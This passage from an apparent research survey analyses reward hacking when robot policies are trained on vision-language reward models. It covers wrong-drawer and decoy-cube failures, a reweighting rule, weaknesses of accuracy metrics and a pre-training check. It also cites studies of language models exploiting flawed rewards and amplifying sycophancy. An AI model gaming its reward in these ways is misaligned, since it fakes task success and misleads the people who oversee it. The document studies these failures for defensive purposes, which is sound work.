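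These trials show that a behavior learned in simulation can carry over to a real cabinet. Because all the training took place in the simulator, they don't show what would happen if a policy were trained on the real robot, with Robometer scoring real camera images.

In another control, run in simulation, the researchers rescored each attempt on images that showed the upper and lower drawers back in their starting positions. Training on those scores removed the extra wrong-object failures, so the undeserved reward had come from the visible movement of the upper drawer.

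All of this evidence comes from one group and two tasks, with between one and eight training runs per reward. Each policy was trained only for its own task. The setups also made it easy to act on the wrong object, because the upper drawer was already partly open and half of the stacking demonstrations used the wrong cube. In the simulated runs that trained the whole action-refining network, the starting policies already made wrong-object failures in 14% to 20% of attempts, so these runs show how training amplifies an existing tendency but provide little evidence about whether a policy that never touches the wrong object would start to.

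### Models that draw pictures and answer questions

Policies that don't control robots have exploited visual rewards too. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2024) rewarded an image generator when a VLM judged that its picture contained the requested number of animals, and the generator learned to write text resembling the number into the picture instead. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained VLMs to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. The simplest reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favored refusals. For a 2-billion-parameter model, this reward rose during training while response quality fell by about one point on a ten-point scale, and the judge classified 42.6% of responses as reward hacking. The judge was a much larger VLM, so these figures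 include its mistakes. A 32-billion-parameter model did better, at 18.3%, but 54.9% of its responses were still worse than before reinforcement learning. On questions about charts, a reward for correct formatting grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew only 1.1-fold.

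## Why training makes high-scoring failures more common

A servo controller starts at one pose and moves to reduce the image error, whereas policy training compares the scores of many attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A comparable procedure for servoing would run the controller from a thousand starting poses and keep the runs that end with the smallest image error. It would discard runs stuck in a local minimum, because some of their error remains, but keep runs that end at a wrong pose with zero error, as can happen with three dots. Comparing many attempts therefore helps against local minima but doesn't remove false positives.

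A learned reward model can score a false positive higher than a real success. In servoing, a wrong pose can at best tie with the goal, because no error is smaller than zero. But a reward model isn't guaranteed to give a real success its highest possible score. In the drawer experiment, Robometer gave the first starting policy's successes an average of 0.64 out of 1, which leaves room for a failure to score higher.

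The thousand servo runs are only partly like policy training, which shifts probabilities a little at a time and can't reinforce a behavior that the policy never produces.

### The reweighting rule

How far the probabilities shift depends on how strongly training pursues the score. Researchers often restrain it with a penalty for departing from the initial policy. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the initial policy produces the attempt τ, π(τ) the probability under a new policy, and r(τ) the attempt's score. The best new policy maximizes

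E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the new policy's average score. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the new policy's attempts. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets its weight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the same objective for training language models on human preferences.

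To find the best policy, define

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

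Training multiplies each attempt's probability by exp(r/β), whether or not the attempt succeeded, and then rescales the probabilities. With β = 0.5, an attempt that scores 0.9 becomes about five times as likely as before, relative to one that scores 0.1.

A large β means weak optimization. In that case exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and an outcome with initial share p and average score r_c changes its share by about

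p (r_c − r_avg) / β

where r_avg is the average score of all attempts. The outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above r_avg. A type of failure can therefore grow even if successes score higher, as long as enough other failures score lower.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. They also show that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), so a behavior that the initial policy almost never produces grows slowly at first, and one it never produces can't grow.

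### Reweighting the drawer attempts

Of the first starting policy's 512 attempts, 17.2% were successes, 14.1% were wrong-object failures and 68.7% were other failures. Luo and colleagues report average Robometer scores of 0.64 for the successes, 0.61 for the wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Successes and wrong-object failures both score far above the overall average, so the rule predicts that both will become more common.

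Suppose β = 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score for its outcome. The rule then multiplies the shares of successes, wrong-object failures and other failures by about 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4. After rescaling, the shares are about 30%, 23% and 47%. The value of β is arbitrary and real scores vary within each outcome, so these figures don't predict the result of a particular training run. They show how successes and wrong-object failures can both become more common as low-scoring failures become less common.

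Successes score slightly higher than wrong-object failures, so stronger optimization would eventually reduce these failures, but only after the average score of the reweighted attempts passes 0.61. By then, wrong-object failures have reached about 37% of attempts and successes 59%. The actual training runs ended far short of that point, with other failures still making up almost half of all attempts.

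### Which attempts compete

For training to make an outcome more common, that outcome must score higher than the average of the attempts it can replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so its score should be compared with the average over all attempts. The stacking policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the target.

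With the target in the second position, decoy stacks scored 0.52 on average, well above the overall average of 0.34, so a comparison with all attempts would have predicted that training would make them more common. But target stacks averaged 0.73, and training eliminated the decoy stacks. With the cubes swapped, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, and training made decoy stacks more common, as the rule predicted.

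Applying the rule therefore requires some knowledge of how the policy makes its choices, and a researcher could pick whichever comparison fits the result. The stacking predictions avoid that problem because they were made before training.

### When failures hold the top scores

In the repeat of the drawer experiment with a second starting policy, Robometer scored wrong-object failures higher than successes, at 0.70 against 0.63, with an overall average of 0.34. The same simplified calculation gives these shares for the two starting policies:

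| β | First policy, successes | First policy, wrong-object failures | Second policy, successes | Second policy, wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 23% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 36% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 41% | 59% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 15% | 4% | 96% |

Under weak optimization, the two policies behave alike. As optimization gets stronger, the second policy's success rate peaks at about 45% and then collapses, because once the low-scoring failures are gone, wrong-object failures can become more common only by replacing successes. Luo and colleagues describe these as two regimes of one rule. Success and a particular failure grow together in the first regime, while the second is the more familiar form of reward hacking, in which the failure replaces success.

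Under strong optimization, exp(r/β) gives nearly all the weight to the highest scores, so average scores don't determine whether the success rate rises or falls. Suppose every success of the first policy scores 0.64, while 90% of its wrong-object failures score 0.59 and the other 10% score 0.79. The failures still average 0.61, but at β = 0.02 the success rate falls below 1% instead of rising to 85%. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about language models, where rare responses with extreme scores can reverse the direction of change.

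Most of Robometer's top scores on the drawer task went to failures. Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 attempts by the second starting policy and by policies trained from it. Wrong-object failures made up 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts and 156 of the top 256. In both groups, the rest were successes.

Full training from this policy stayed in the first regime, and success and wrong-object failures both rose. The simpler selectors, which only chose among 24 noise sequences, reached the second regime when the GRPO training algorithm concentrated their choices on the highest-scoring sequences.

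### How well the rule predicts training

The selectors are the best test of the rule because they can only change how often they use each noise sequence. Luo and colleagues estimated each sequence's average score, success rate and wrong-object rate from several hundred attempts that didn't come from the trained selector. They then reweighted the sequences and compared the predicted changes with the measured ones in 26 settings, covering both tasks, two reward models and two training algorithms. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for successes.

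This success comes partly from hindsight, because the researchers chose β in each setting to match the increase in reward that training had produced. The test therefore measures how well the rule predicts outcomes once that increase is known. The settings also overlap, since most stacking runs count twice, once for each decoy color. The calculation was only approximate for the stacking selectors, which took the camera image into account.

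Applying the weak-optimization condition doesn't require fitting β. Across the five drawer runs on Robometer, the measured increase in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between those failures' average score and the overall average, but only 0.10 with how reliably Robometer scored a success above a wrong-object failure. Five runs are too few for precise estimates, but the difference fits the condition, which allows a failure to become more common without scoring higher than success.

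For full training, the researchers reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts individually, again matching the measured increase in reward. The changes are in percentage points:

| Starting policy and reward | Success, predicted | Success, measured | Wrong-object failures, predicted | Wrong-object failures, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Robometer | +9.7 | +10.0 | +7.2 | +10.2 |
| First, true drawer opening | +14.3 | +14.5 | −2.5 | +1.9 |
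| Second, Robometer | +4.1 | +8.4 | +3.9 | +3.8 |
| Second, success classifier | +33.3 | +15.9 | −5.8 | −1.1 |

The classifier in the last row is a simple statistical model (a logistic classifier) that the researchers fitted to outcomes recorded by the simulator. The rule got the direction right for every change that was statistically clear. Its one wrong sign was for wrong-object failures under the true reward, where the measured change was within the margin of error.

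The rule predicts the size of the changes less reliably. The second policy's success rate rose twice as much as predicted when trained with Robometer, but only half as much as predicted with the classifier. Reweighting only shifts probability among behaviors the initial policy already had, whereas full training also creates new ones. With the classifier, the score rose much more than the success rate can explain, so the trained policy probably found ways to score well that were rare or absent in the initial attempts. Luo and colleagues therefore call the rule a first-order description of full training.

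### False positives and missed successes

The rule also suggests why accepting failures can do more harm than rejecting successes. If a yes-or-no reward always judges the same attempt the same way, then as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to attempts that earn the reward. The final success rate is therefore the fraction of rewarded attempts that really succeeded. The first starting policy had 88 successes and 424 failures. If the reward rejects half of the successes but accepts no failures, the success rate still rises to 100%. If it accepts every success and one failure in ten, it rewards 88 successes and about 42 failures, and the success rate stops at about 68%. This calculation leaves out training time, which missed successes can increase.

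*VLAW* (2026) deliberately accepted more missed successes to reduce false positives. Its VLM was too optimistic when it answered yes or no, so the paper counted a robot's attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This threshold substantially reduced false positives in 40 hand-labeled recordings.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, compared the two kinds of error in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent had to collect a key and leave through a door. To control the errors, they replaced the VLM with a program that read the agent's position and rewarded it for following written instructions. The agents in this table also received a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states:

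| Reward for following instructions | Agents that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Accurate | 100% |
| Small rewards for only coming near a target | 73.3% |
| Rewards for later steps before earlier ones were complete | 16.7% |

In the last case, the agents kept heading for the door without first getting the key. Huang and colleagues treat agents with no instruction reward as if they had a reward that missed every success, and conclude that false positives are worse. But those agents succeeded because the exploration bonus led them to the goal. Without the bonus, agents with no instruction reward never reached it, while agents with an accurate one always did. A reward that missed every success would therefore be disastrous for a robot with no other source of reward.

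They also give a theoretical argument that treats the reward as an estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn. If the estimate is never too high, an existing theorem limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The limit still holds when the reward model misses successes, but a single false positive can remove it. The experiments are stronger evidence, because a policy can still perform well without this guarantee.

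Actual VLM rewards did badly in the same study, even when they looked accurate beforehand. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, 98% of the recordings that one fine-tuned model accepted were correct, but agents trained with its rewards scored 9.4, while the same algorithm scored 16.8 without them. These models compared images with sentences in games, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a robot trained on Robometer.

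Research on language models has examined reward errors in more detail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies in which a program or another model grades a language model's answers. In a programming experiment, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) added random errors to the reward, keeping the sum of the false-positive and missed-success rates at 70%. The trained model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were missed successes, and 14.6 when most were false positives, so false positives were slightly worse at the same combined rate.

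High-scoring failures do far more damage when the model can learn to produce them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with a deliberately flawed reward. When wrong answers earned the reward for containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with an accurate reward. A similar flaw triggered by "Certainly" held accuracy at 64.3%. When a trigger earned the undeserved reward only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. The damage depended mainly on how often the triggering behavior appeared before training and how well it aligned with the true reward. The reweighting rule depends on similar quantities, namely a failure's initial share and how far its score exceeds those of competing attempts.

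Random errors are easier to tolerate because no behavior can reliably earn the undeserved reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed the test results for whole groups of programs at random during training. They drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a wrong program that earned a reward once would usually fail the next time. With 20% of the groups reversed, average performance stayed within one percentage point of performance after training without errors, although given the margin of error, the loss could be nearly three points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

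Even persistent false positives don't always spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a standard set of programming problems whose tests accept some incorrect programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these errors inflated the training reward, but they didn't become more common over 800 training steps or reduce accuracy on new problems. The errors were tied to particular problems, and the model couldn't turn them into a general strategy. The false positive for opening the upper drawer is easier to exploit because the policy already opened that drawer sometimes and could learn to do it more often.

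## Testing a visual reward before training on it

A training run can take thousands of attempts, so researchers want to know beforehand whether they can trust the reward model. The usual test is to have the model score recordings with known outcomes and measure how often, or by how much, it is wrong. Two groups have examined whether this test predicts training results, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

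Lee and colleagues found that reward models that score recordings more accurately tend to produce more successful policies. They took several versions of a VLM, from the original model to later stages of fine-tuning, and measured each version's mean absolute error (MAE) on held-out recordings, which is the average distance between the predicted and true scores on a five-level scale. They then trained policies on three simulated tasks with each version as the reward. The correlation between reward accuracy and policy success was 0.83. In real-robot trials, policies trained with RoboReward-8B, which had an MAE of 0.665 on the group's benchmark, also outperformed those trained with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which had an MAE of 0.906.

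The robot result adds little, since two models can only be ranked in two ways. The simulated result is stronger, but it covers versions ranging from untrained to fully fine-tuned, which makes a correlation easier to find. It doesn't show that MAE can pick the better of two good models. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, a 2026 paper, offers some further support. It tested two reward models on about 10,000 attempts in each of four groups of simulated tasks. Both did poorly on one group, and policies improved least on that same group.

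Luo and colleagues found that a reward model can pass an accuracy test and still train a policy to open the wrong drawer. On their drawer task, the reward model Robometer separated successes from failures well, but training on it raised wrong-object failures from 14% to 25% of attempts.

Both findings can be true because the two groups measured different outcomes. Lee and colleagues counted successes, which also rose in the drawer experiment, so Robometer was a useful reward by that measure. The accuracy test missed the wrong-object failures because most of the failures in the average were easy to recognize.

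### How easy failures raise the average

Luo and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5.

The first starting policy had 88 successes and 424 failures, which makes 37,312 pairs. In 30,976 of these, the failure is one in which the robot mostly achieved little with any drawer, and Robometer's AUROC is 0.914. In the other 6,336, the failure is a wrong-object failure, and the AUROC is 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure weights the two by their share of the failures:

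(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

Robometer's overall AUROC of 0.85 depends little on how well it handles the difficult comparison, between successes and wrong-object failures. The AUROC would still be 0.76 if every wrong-object failure outscored every success, and it would be 0.93 if every success outscored every wrong-object failure.

The experiment with the second starting policy comes close to the bad case. Over 20,992 attempts by that policy and the policies trained from it, Robometer had an overall AUROC of 0.813, but it usually scored a wrong-object failure above a success, with an AUROC of 0.372 for that comparison.

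MAE has the same weakness. A reward model could treat every wrong drawer as a perfect success and still have a lower MAE than RoboReward-8B has on the benchmark. If it gave a 5 instead of a 1 to each of the 72 wrong-object failures among the first starting policy's 512 attempts, and scored the other attempts correctly, its MAE would be 4 × 72/512, or about 0.56.

### When low error allows high regret

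A policy's regret is how far its true reward falls below that of the best possible policy. Luo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), for the result that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret.

A short calculation shows why the test recordings matter so much. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, every attempt the robot could make has a probability of at least p in the test data, and the average error is ε. No single attempt can then be wrong by more than ε/p, because that attempt alone would push the average above ε. A policy that maximizes the learned reward can lose that much by overrating its own attempts, and the same again by underrating the best policy's. Therefore

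regret ≤ 2ε/p

If p is large, a small ε guarantees low regret. But some robot failures are very rare in any test set. Suppose one type of failure makes up 1 in 1,000 recordings, and the model's only mistake is to score it 1 instead of 0. The average error is only 0.001, but the bound is at least 2, which rules out nothing. A policy that learns to produce this failure every time has a regret of 1 if success was possible.

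This calculation therefore depends on coverage, meaning how much of what a trained policy might do already appears in the test data. Recording more expert demonstrations doesn't help much if the policy's mistakes look nothing like them.

### Scoring the starting policy's own failures

The reweighting rule suggests a test that looks directly at the failures a policy already makes. Luo and colleagues give it in four steps:

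1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation seeds.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine experiments. As before, the comparison is with all attempts on the drawer task and with stacks of the target cube on the stacking task. In the two experiments marked "reset", Robometer scored images in which the researchers had returned the unnamed objects to their starting positions. The last column gives the difference, in percentage points, between training on each reward and training on the true reward.

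| Experiment | Reward | Wrong-object average | Compared with | Predicted increase? | Extra wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | +9.2 |
| Drawer, first policy | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | +9.7 |
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer, recommended reward | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | +9.2 |
| Drawer, second policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | +5.3 |
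| Drawer, first policy | Robometer, reset | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | +68.8 |
| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, near-red or blue decoy | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | Robometer, reset | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 0.0 |

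All nine predictions were correct. The researchers made all except those in the first and fourth rows before training. This is good evidence, though weaker than nine independent tests would be, because four of the experiments share a starting policy and all nine come from the same group and cover only two tasks.

The check predicts the direction of the change but gives little information about its size. Robometer's gap on the drawer task was larger with the second starting policy than with the first, but the increase in wrong-object failures was smaller. Gaps from different reward models are even harder to compare because the models use their scales differently.

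One pass of the starting policy took between 120 and 512 attempts, or about 2% to 10% of the 5,040 in a training run. In a simulator, the labels come from recorded object positions, but on a real robot someone has to watch the videos. Luo and colleagues had 120 labeled trials of the starting policy on the physical drawer. Robometer scored the wrong-object failures in those videos 0.59 on average, the successes 0.34, and all attempts 0.10. The check therefore predicts trouble on real images too, but only ten of those trials were wrong-object failures, and nobody has yet trained a policy on them to see if the prediction holds.

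The five selector runs on the drawer task showed that AUROC is a worse warning, even when calculated only between successes and wrong-object failures. It leaves out the low-scoring failures that training replaces.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a reward model gives every success 0.9, every wrong-object failure 0.6 and every other failure 0.1. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but the first starting policy's average score is about 0.31, below the score for wrong-object failures, so the check raises a warning. With β = 0.5, the reweighting rule raises wrong-object failures from 14% to 20% of attempts and successes from 17% to 44%. Optimizing more strongly, with β = 0.1, reduces wrong-object failures to about 4%. The warning therefore applies to early training, and stronger optimization can reverse the increase in wrong-object failures if the reward model ranks successes highest.

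The greatest limitation is that someone has to think of the failure in advance. Luo and colleagues knew to look for the upper drawer. A researcher who didn't know what to look for could watch every failed attempt that scored above average. This would reveal some unexpected problems, but only those the starting policy already produces. A failure that occurs in 1% of attempts has a 30% chance of not appearing in 120 trials.

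Servo engineers can sometimes find a controller's local minima without having to name them beforehand. Colotti and colleagues did this by solving for all the poses at which a controller stops. Their method needs equations linking the camera's pose to the error. No such equations exist for a VLM, so the check has to rely on samples.

### Changing the words and keeping the video

Researchers can also test the reward without new robot attempts by rescoring existing videos with a changed instruction. If the new instruction names a different object, the scores should change accordingly.

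Luo and colleagues did this with 3,584 drawer attempts by the first starting policy and six policies trained from it. The table gives Robometer's average score:

| Instruction | Middle drawer opened | Only the upper drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

When the instruction named the top drawer, the attempts in the last column should have scored higher, but their average went down slightly. Robometer detected that a video didn't show anyone picking up a cup, but not which drawer the instruction meant. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake, giving 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one.

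This test is useful only if the replacement instruction is close to the original. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) paired every video with every instruction in two collections of robot tasks. Reward models trained on robot data separated the correct pairs from the mismatched ones. Most of the mismatched instructions were probably obviously different from the correct one, so a model can separate the pairs without knowing which of two similar objects the robot should use.

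The opposite test rewords the instruction without changing its meaning, so the score should stay the same. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, using 2,390 real-robot recordings and 21,673 rewordings. The rewordings replaced words with synonyms, rearranged the sentence, or switched between describing the action and describing the desired result. Three language models checked each rewording, and the researchers discarded it if any model found a change in meaning. In a sample of 210 rewordings, this filter caught 24 of the 25 altered meanings that human annotators had found.

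A contradiction occurs when one wording gets a recording a score of 1 or 2 and another gets the same recording a 4 or 5. The table shows the share of recordings with a contradiction, along with the average error for the last type of rewording:

| Model | Synonyms | Rearranged | Result or action | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 33% | 31% | 0.817 |
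| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% | 1.015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% | 0.970 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3% | 10% | 11% | 0.453 |

Within a model family, larger models tended to contradict themselves more often. Extra reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent but GPT-5.1 more consistent. The benchmark doesn't cover the strongest models released since, so these percentages may not apply to them.

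Jeung and colleagues also had each model use its scores to choose the best of 20 recordings. They measured regret, the difference in true progress between the best recording available and the one chosen. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same average error, but their regrets were 1.33 and 0.58. Choosing at random would give 1.40, so Flash-Lite's scores were nearly useless for this purpose, which couldn't be seen from its average error. Across 11 models, the contradiction rate correlated with regret at 0.88. The experiment didn't train a policy, so it shows only that inconsistent models pick worse recordings.

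Consistency can also be misleading, because a reward model that ignored the instruction entirely would give the same score however the instruction was worded. RoboReward-8B is among the most consistent models in the benchmark, yet its scores hardly changed when the instruction named a different drawer. A useful test therefore needs instructions that should change the score as well as rewordings that shouldn't affect it.

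For a single training run, the exact wording of the instruction may matter more than whether the reward is consistent across many wordings. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, rewording one instruction stopped a VLM from accepting unfinished clips. Anyone using the four-step check should therefore score the attempts with the exact instruction they will use in training.

### RoboRewardBench and newer judges

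RoboRewardBench, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues published with their reward models, has 2,831 recordings of real robots. About a thousand come from RoboArena, where people scored the attempts of different robot policies. The rest started as successful demonstrations. To create failures, the researchers paired some videos with instructions the robot hadn't carried out and cut others short. A person then checked every example.

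The overall score averages the error across subsets. One subset, RoboArena, supplies over a third of the recordings, but the published figures imply that it accounts for only about 5% of the score. The ranking therefore depends mostly on constructed failures, whereas a reward model used in training will have to score the policy's own mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, ranked fifth of 22 models with an overall error of 0.851, but its error on RoboArena was 1.234.

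Of the 2025 models that Lee and colleagues tested, the best were RoboReward-8B at 0.665, GPT-5 mini at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811. In November 2026, Memmel and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra with their method, D&A, and got a lower error than RoboReward, Robometer and every other method they compared. D&A splits the judgment into two steps to stop the model from assuming that the robot did as it was told. A VLM first describes the video, given a list of objects in the scene but not the instruction. In a separate step, the model writes down what success would look like and scores the description against that. With the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, D&A still had a lower error than Robometer.

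Small differences in reported error between papers may not mean much. *Robo2Process* (2026) reports an error of 0.996 for RoboReward-8B on RoboArena before any further training, whereas Lee and colleagues reported 0.768. *Robo2Process* also found that, among 11 open models, those that better understood the stages of a robot task tended to have lower reward errors, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

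Chen (2026) compared newer models as judges of success in *RoboJev*. RoboJev is itself a 27-billion-parameter VLM, fine-tuned on about 52,600 robot recordings. The table gives the AUROC on 268 attempts by SO-101 robot arms and on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that were absent from RoboJev's robot training data:

| Judge | SO-101 | Unfamiliar labs and robots |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 0.993 | 0.890 |
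| The same VLM before robot training | 0.979 | 0.900 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.987 | 0.862 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.978 | 0.861 |
| Robometer | 0.777 | 0.818 |

The comparison is rough because the judges received different inputs. RoboJev received ten frames plus final views from other cameras, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 received four frames, and Robometer received the whole video. Still, every judge except Robometer did worse in unfamiliar settings, where fine-tuning on robots gave RoboJev no advantage. The average gap between RoboJev's predicted success rates and the actual rates also grew from 3 to 15 percentage points, so a threshold chosen on familiar recordings may be wrong elsewhere.

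These figures, like Robometer's AUROC of 0.85 on the drawer task, are averages over all failures. The 0.85 is higher than either of Robometer's results in the table, so by AUROC the drawer task looks like one of the safer places to use Robometer.

Chen also had a person label 200 videos from public datasets. The outcome was unclear in 65 of them, which the accuracy figures exclude. Excluding them is sensible for a benchmark, which needs reliable labels, but a training run can't skip an attempt, even when the arm blocks the camera. Chen hasn't tested RoboJev as a training reward and warns that a policy could exploit its errors.

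General progress in AI may not remove these errors quickly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbols. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. Neither benchmark measures how well models judge robot videos, and Kelly and colleagues deliberately wrote questions that some models had failed, so the results don't show how often a VLM would misjudge a drawer.

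More capable VLMs seem to judge robot attempts better on average. Memmel and colleagues tested D&A with 28 models from four families, using price as a proxy for capability, and the more expensive models generally ranked attempts more accurately. They also trained a policy in a scene where it tended to choose the wrong object. The robot was told to put the fruit, a banana, in the bowl, but it kept grasping an ice cream cone and succeeded in only 10% of attempts. D&A gave no reward for attempts with the cone and scored attempts with the banana highly, and after about 90 minutes of training the robot succeeded every time. TOPReward scored both kinds of attempt highly, and the policy trained with it ended at a 5% success rate. This fits the four-step check, but a banana and an ice cream cone look very different. Two drawers in the same cabinet differ mainly in position, and Memmel and colleagues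 didn't test whether D&A can distinguish them.

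## Remedies in servo control and in reward learning

When the four-step check raises a warning, the reward has to change. Stopping training early doesn't help much, since wrong-object failures in the drawer experiment grew along with successes at every checkpoint. Servo engineers have a similar problem when an image error sends a camera the wrong way. They can work out what each repair does, so their repairs help in judging what a new reward might fix.

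### Features and training examples

Engineers can stop the camera's retreat in a 180-degree turn by switching to cylindrical coordinates, which are each corner's distance ρ from the image center and its angle φ around the center. Chaumette and colleagues derive how these change. If the camera only moves forward at v_z and turns about the optical axis at ω_z, then

dρ/dt = (ρ/Z) v_z

dφ/dt = −ω_z

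Moving forward changes only ρ, and turning changes only φ. In the 180-degree case every ρ already matches its goal value, so only φ needs correcting.

The new features also have weaknesses. The angle φ is undefined at the image center, where the interaction matrix becomes singular, and φ is very sensitive to noise near the center. A one-pixel error can change φ by 11 degrees for a point 5 pixels from the center, but by only 0.2 degrees for a point 300 pixels away. The corners also travel in circles instead of straight lines, so they can leave the frame.

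Image moments extend the idea to flat objects of any shape. They are sums over an object's pixels, and an engineer can use them to compute its area, center and orientation. Corke and Hutchinson's partitioned controller also uses area, setting the camera's forward speed to

v_z = k ln(σ*/σ)

where σ² is the area of the target in the image, σ* is the goal value of σ, and k is a positive constant. A half turn doesn't change the area, so the forward speed is zero and the retreat disappears.

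Training examples have a partly similar role for a reward model, because they influence which differences between videos change its score. A model trained only on successes learns little about when to give a low score, and public collections of robot recordings contain few failures. Lee and colleagues therefore turned successes into failures for training, as they did for their benchmark, by changing a video's instruction or cutting the video short. To find new instructions, they used a VLM to describe the video, a language model to propose tasks the robot hadn't carried out, and a VLM check to reject bad proposals. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove would count as no success if the instruction were "clean the pot on the stove". It would count as partial progress if the instruction were to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did move the pepper.

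They trained their 4-billion-parameter model with and without these examples. The table gives the average error on the five-level scale:

| Training examples | Whole benchmark | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Wrong instructions only | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Neither | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The constructed examples greatly reduced the overall error, but that score is based mostly on failures constructed in the same way. The examples made almost no difference on RoboArena's real attempts. Lee and colleagues point out that RoboArena covers only one type of robot, so its failures alone can't teach a model to judge others. Even so, the results show that the model got better at recognizing constructed failures but give little evidence that it got better at judging a policy's own mistakes.

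The larger RoboReward-8B, trained on the same kind of data, still couldn't distinguish the middle drawer from the top one. Luo and colleagues recommend training on harder examples, in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. They didn't train a reward model this way, so it is unknown whether one would learn to distinguish the drawers.

A simpler repair, subtracting Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for "open the middle drawer", made the ranking worse. Videos in which the middle drawer opened averaged 0.679 − 0.747 = −0.068, while wrong-object failures averaged 0.619 − 0.602 = 0.017. A success outscored a wrong-object failure only 19% of the time, because comparing two instructions doesn't help if the model can't connect either one to the right drawer.

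### Information that the image lacks

*2 1/2 D visual servoing* proposes combining image features with pose terms to avoid both local minima and singular configurations. In the version that Chaumette and colleagues describe, the error has six components:

e = (x − x*, y − y*, log(Z/Z*), θu)

Here x and y are the image coordinates of one chosen point, Z is its depth, and θu is the rotation still to be made. The controller turns the camera at −λθu, as in pose-based servoing. It then chooses the linear velocity, allowing for how the turn itself moves the point in the image. Translation alone would change the first three components at these rates:

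dx/dt = (−v_x + x v_z)/Z

dy/dt = (−v_y + y v_z)/Z

d(log Z)/dt = −v_z/Z

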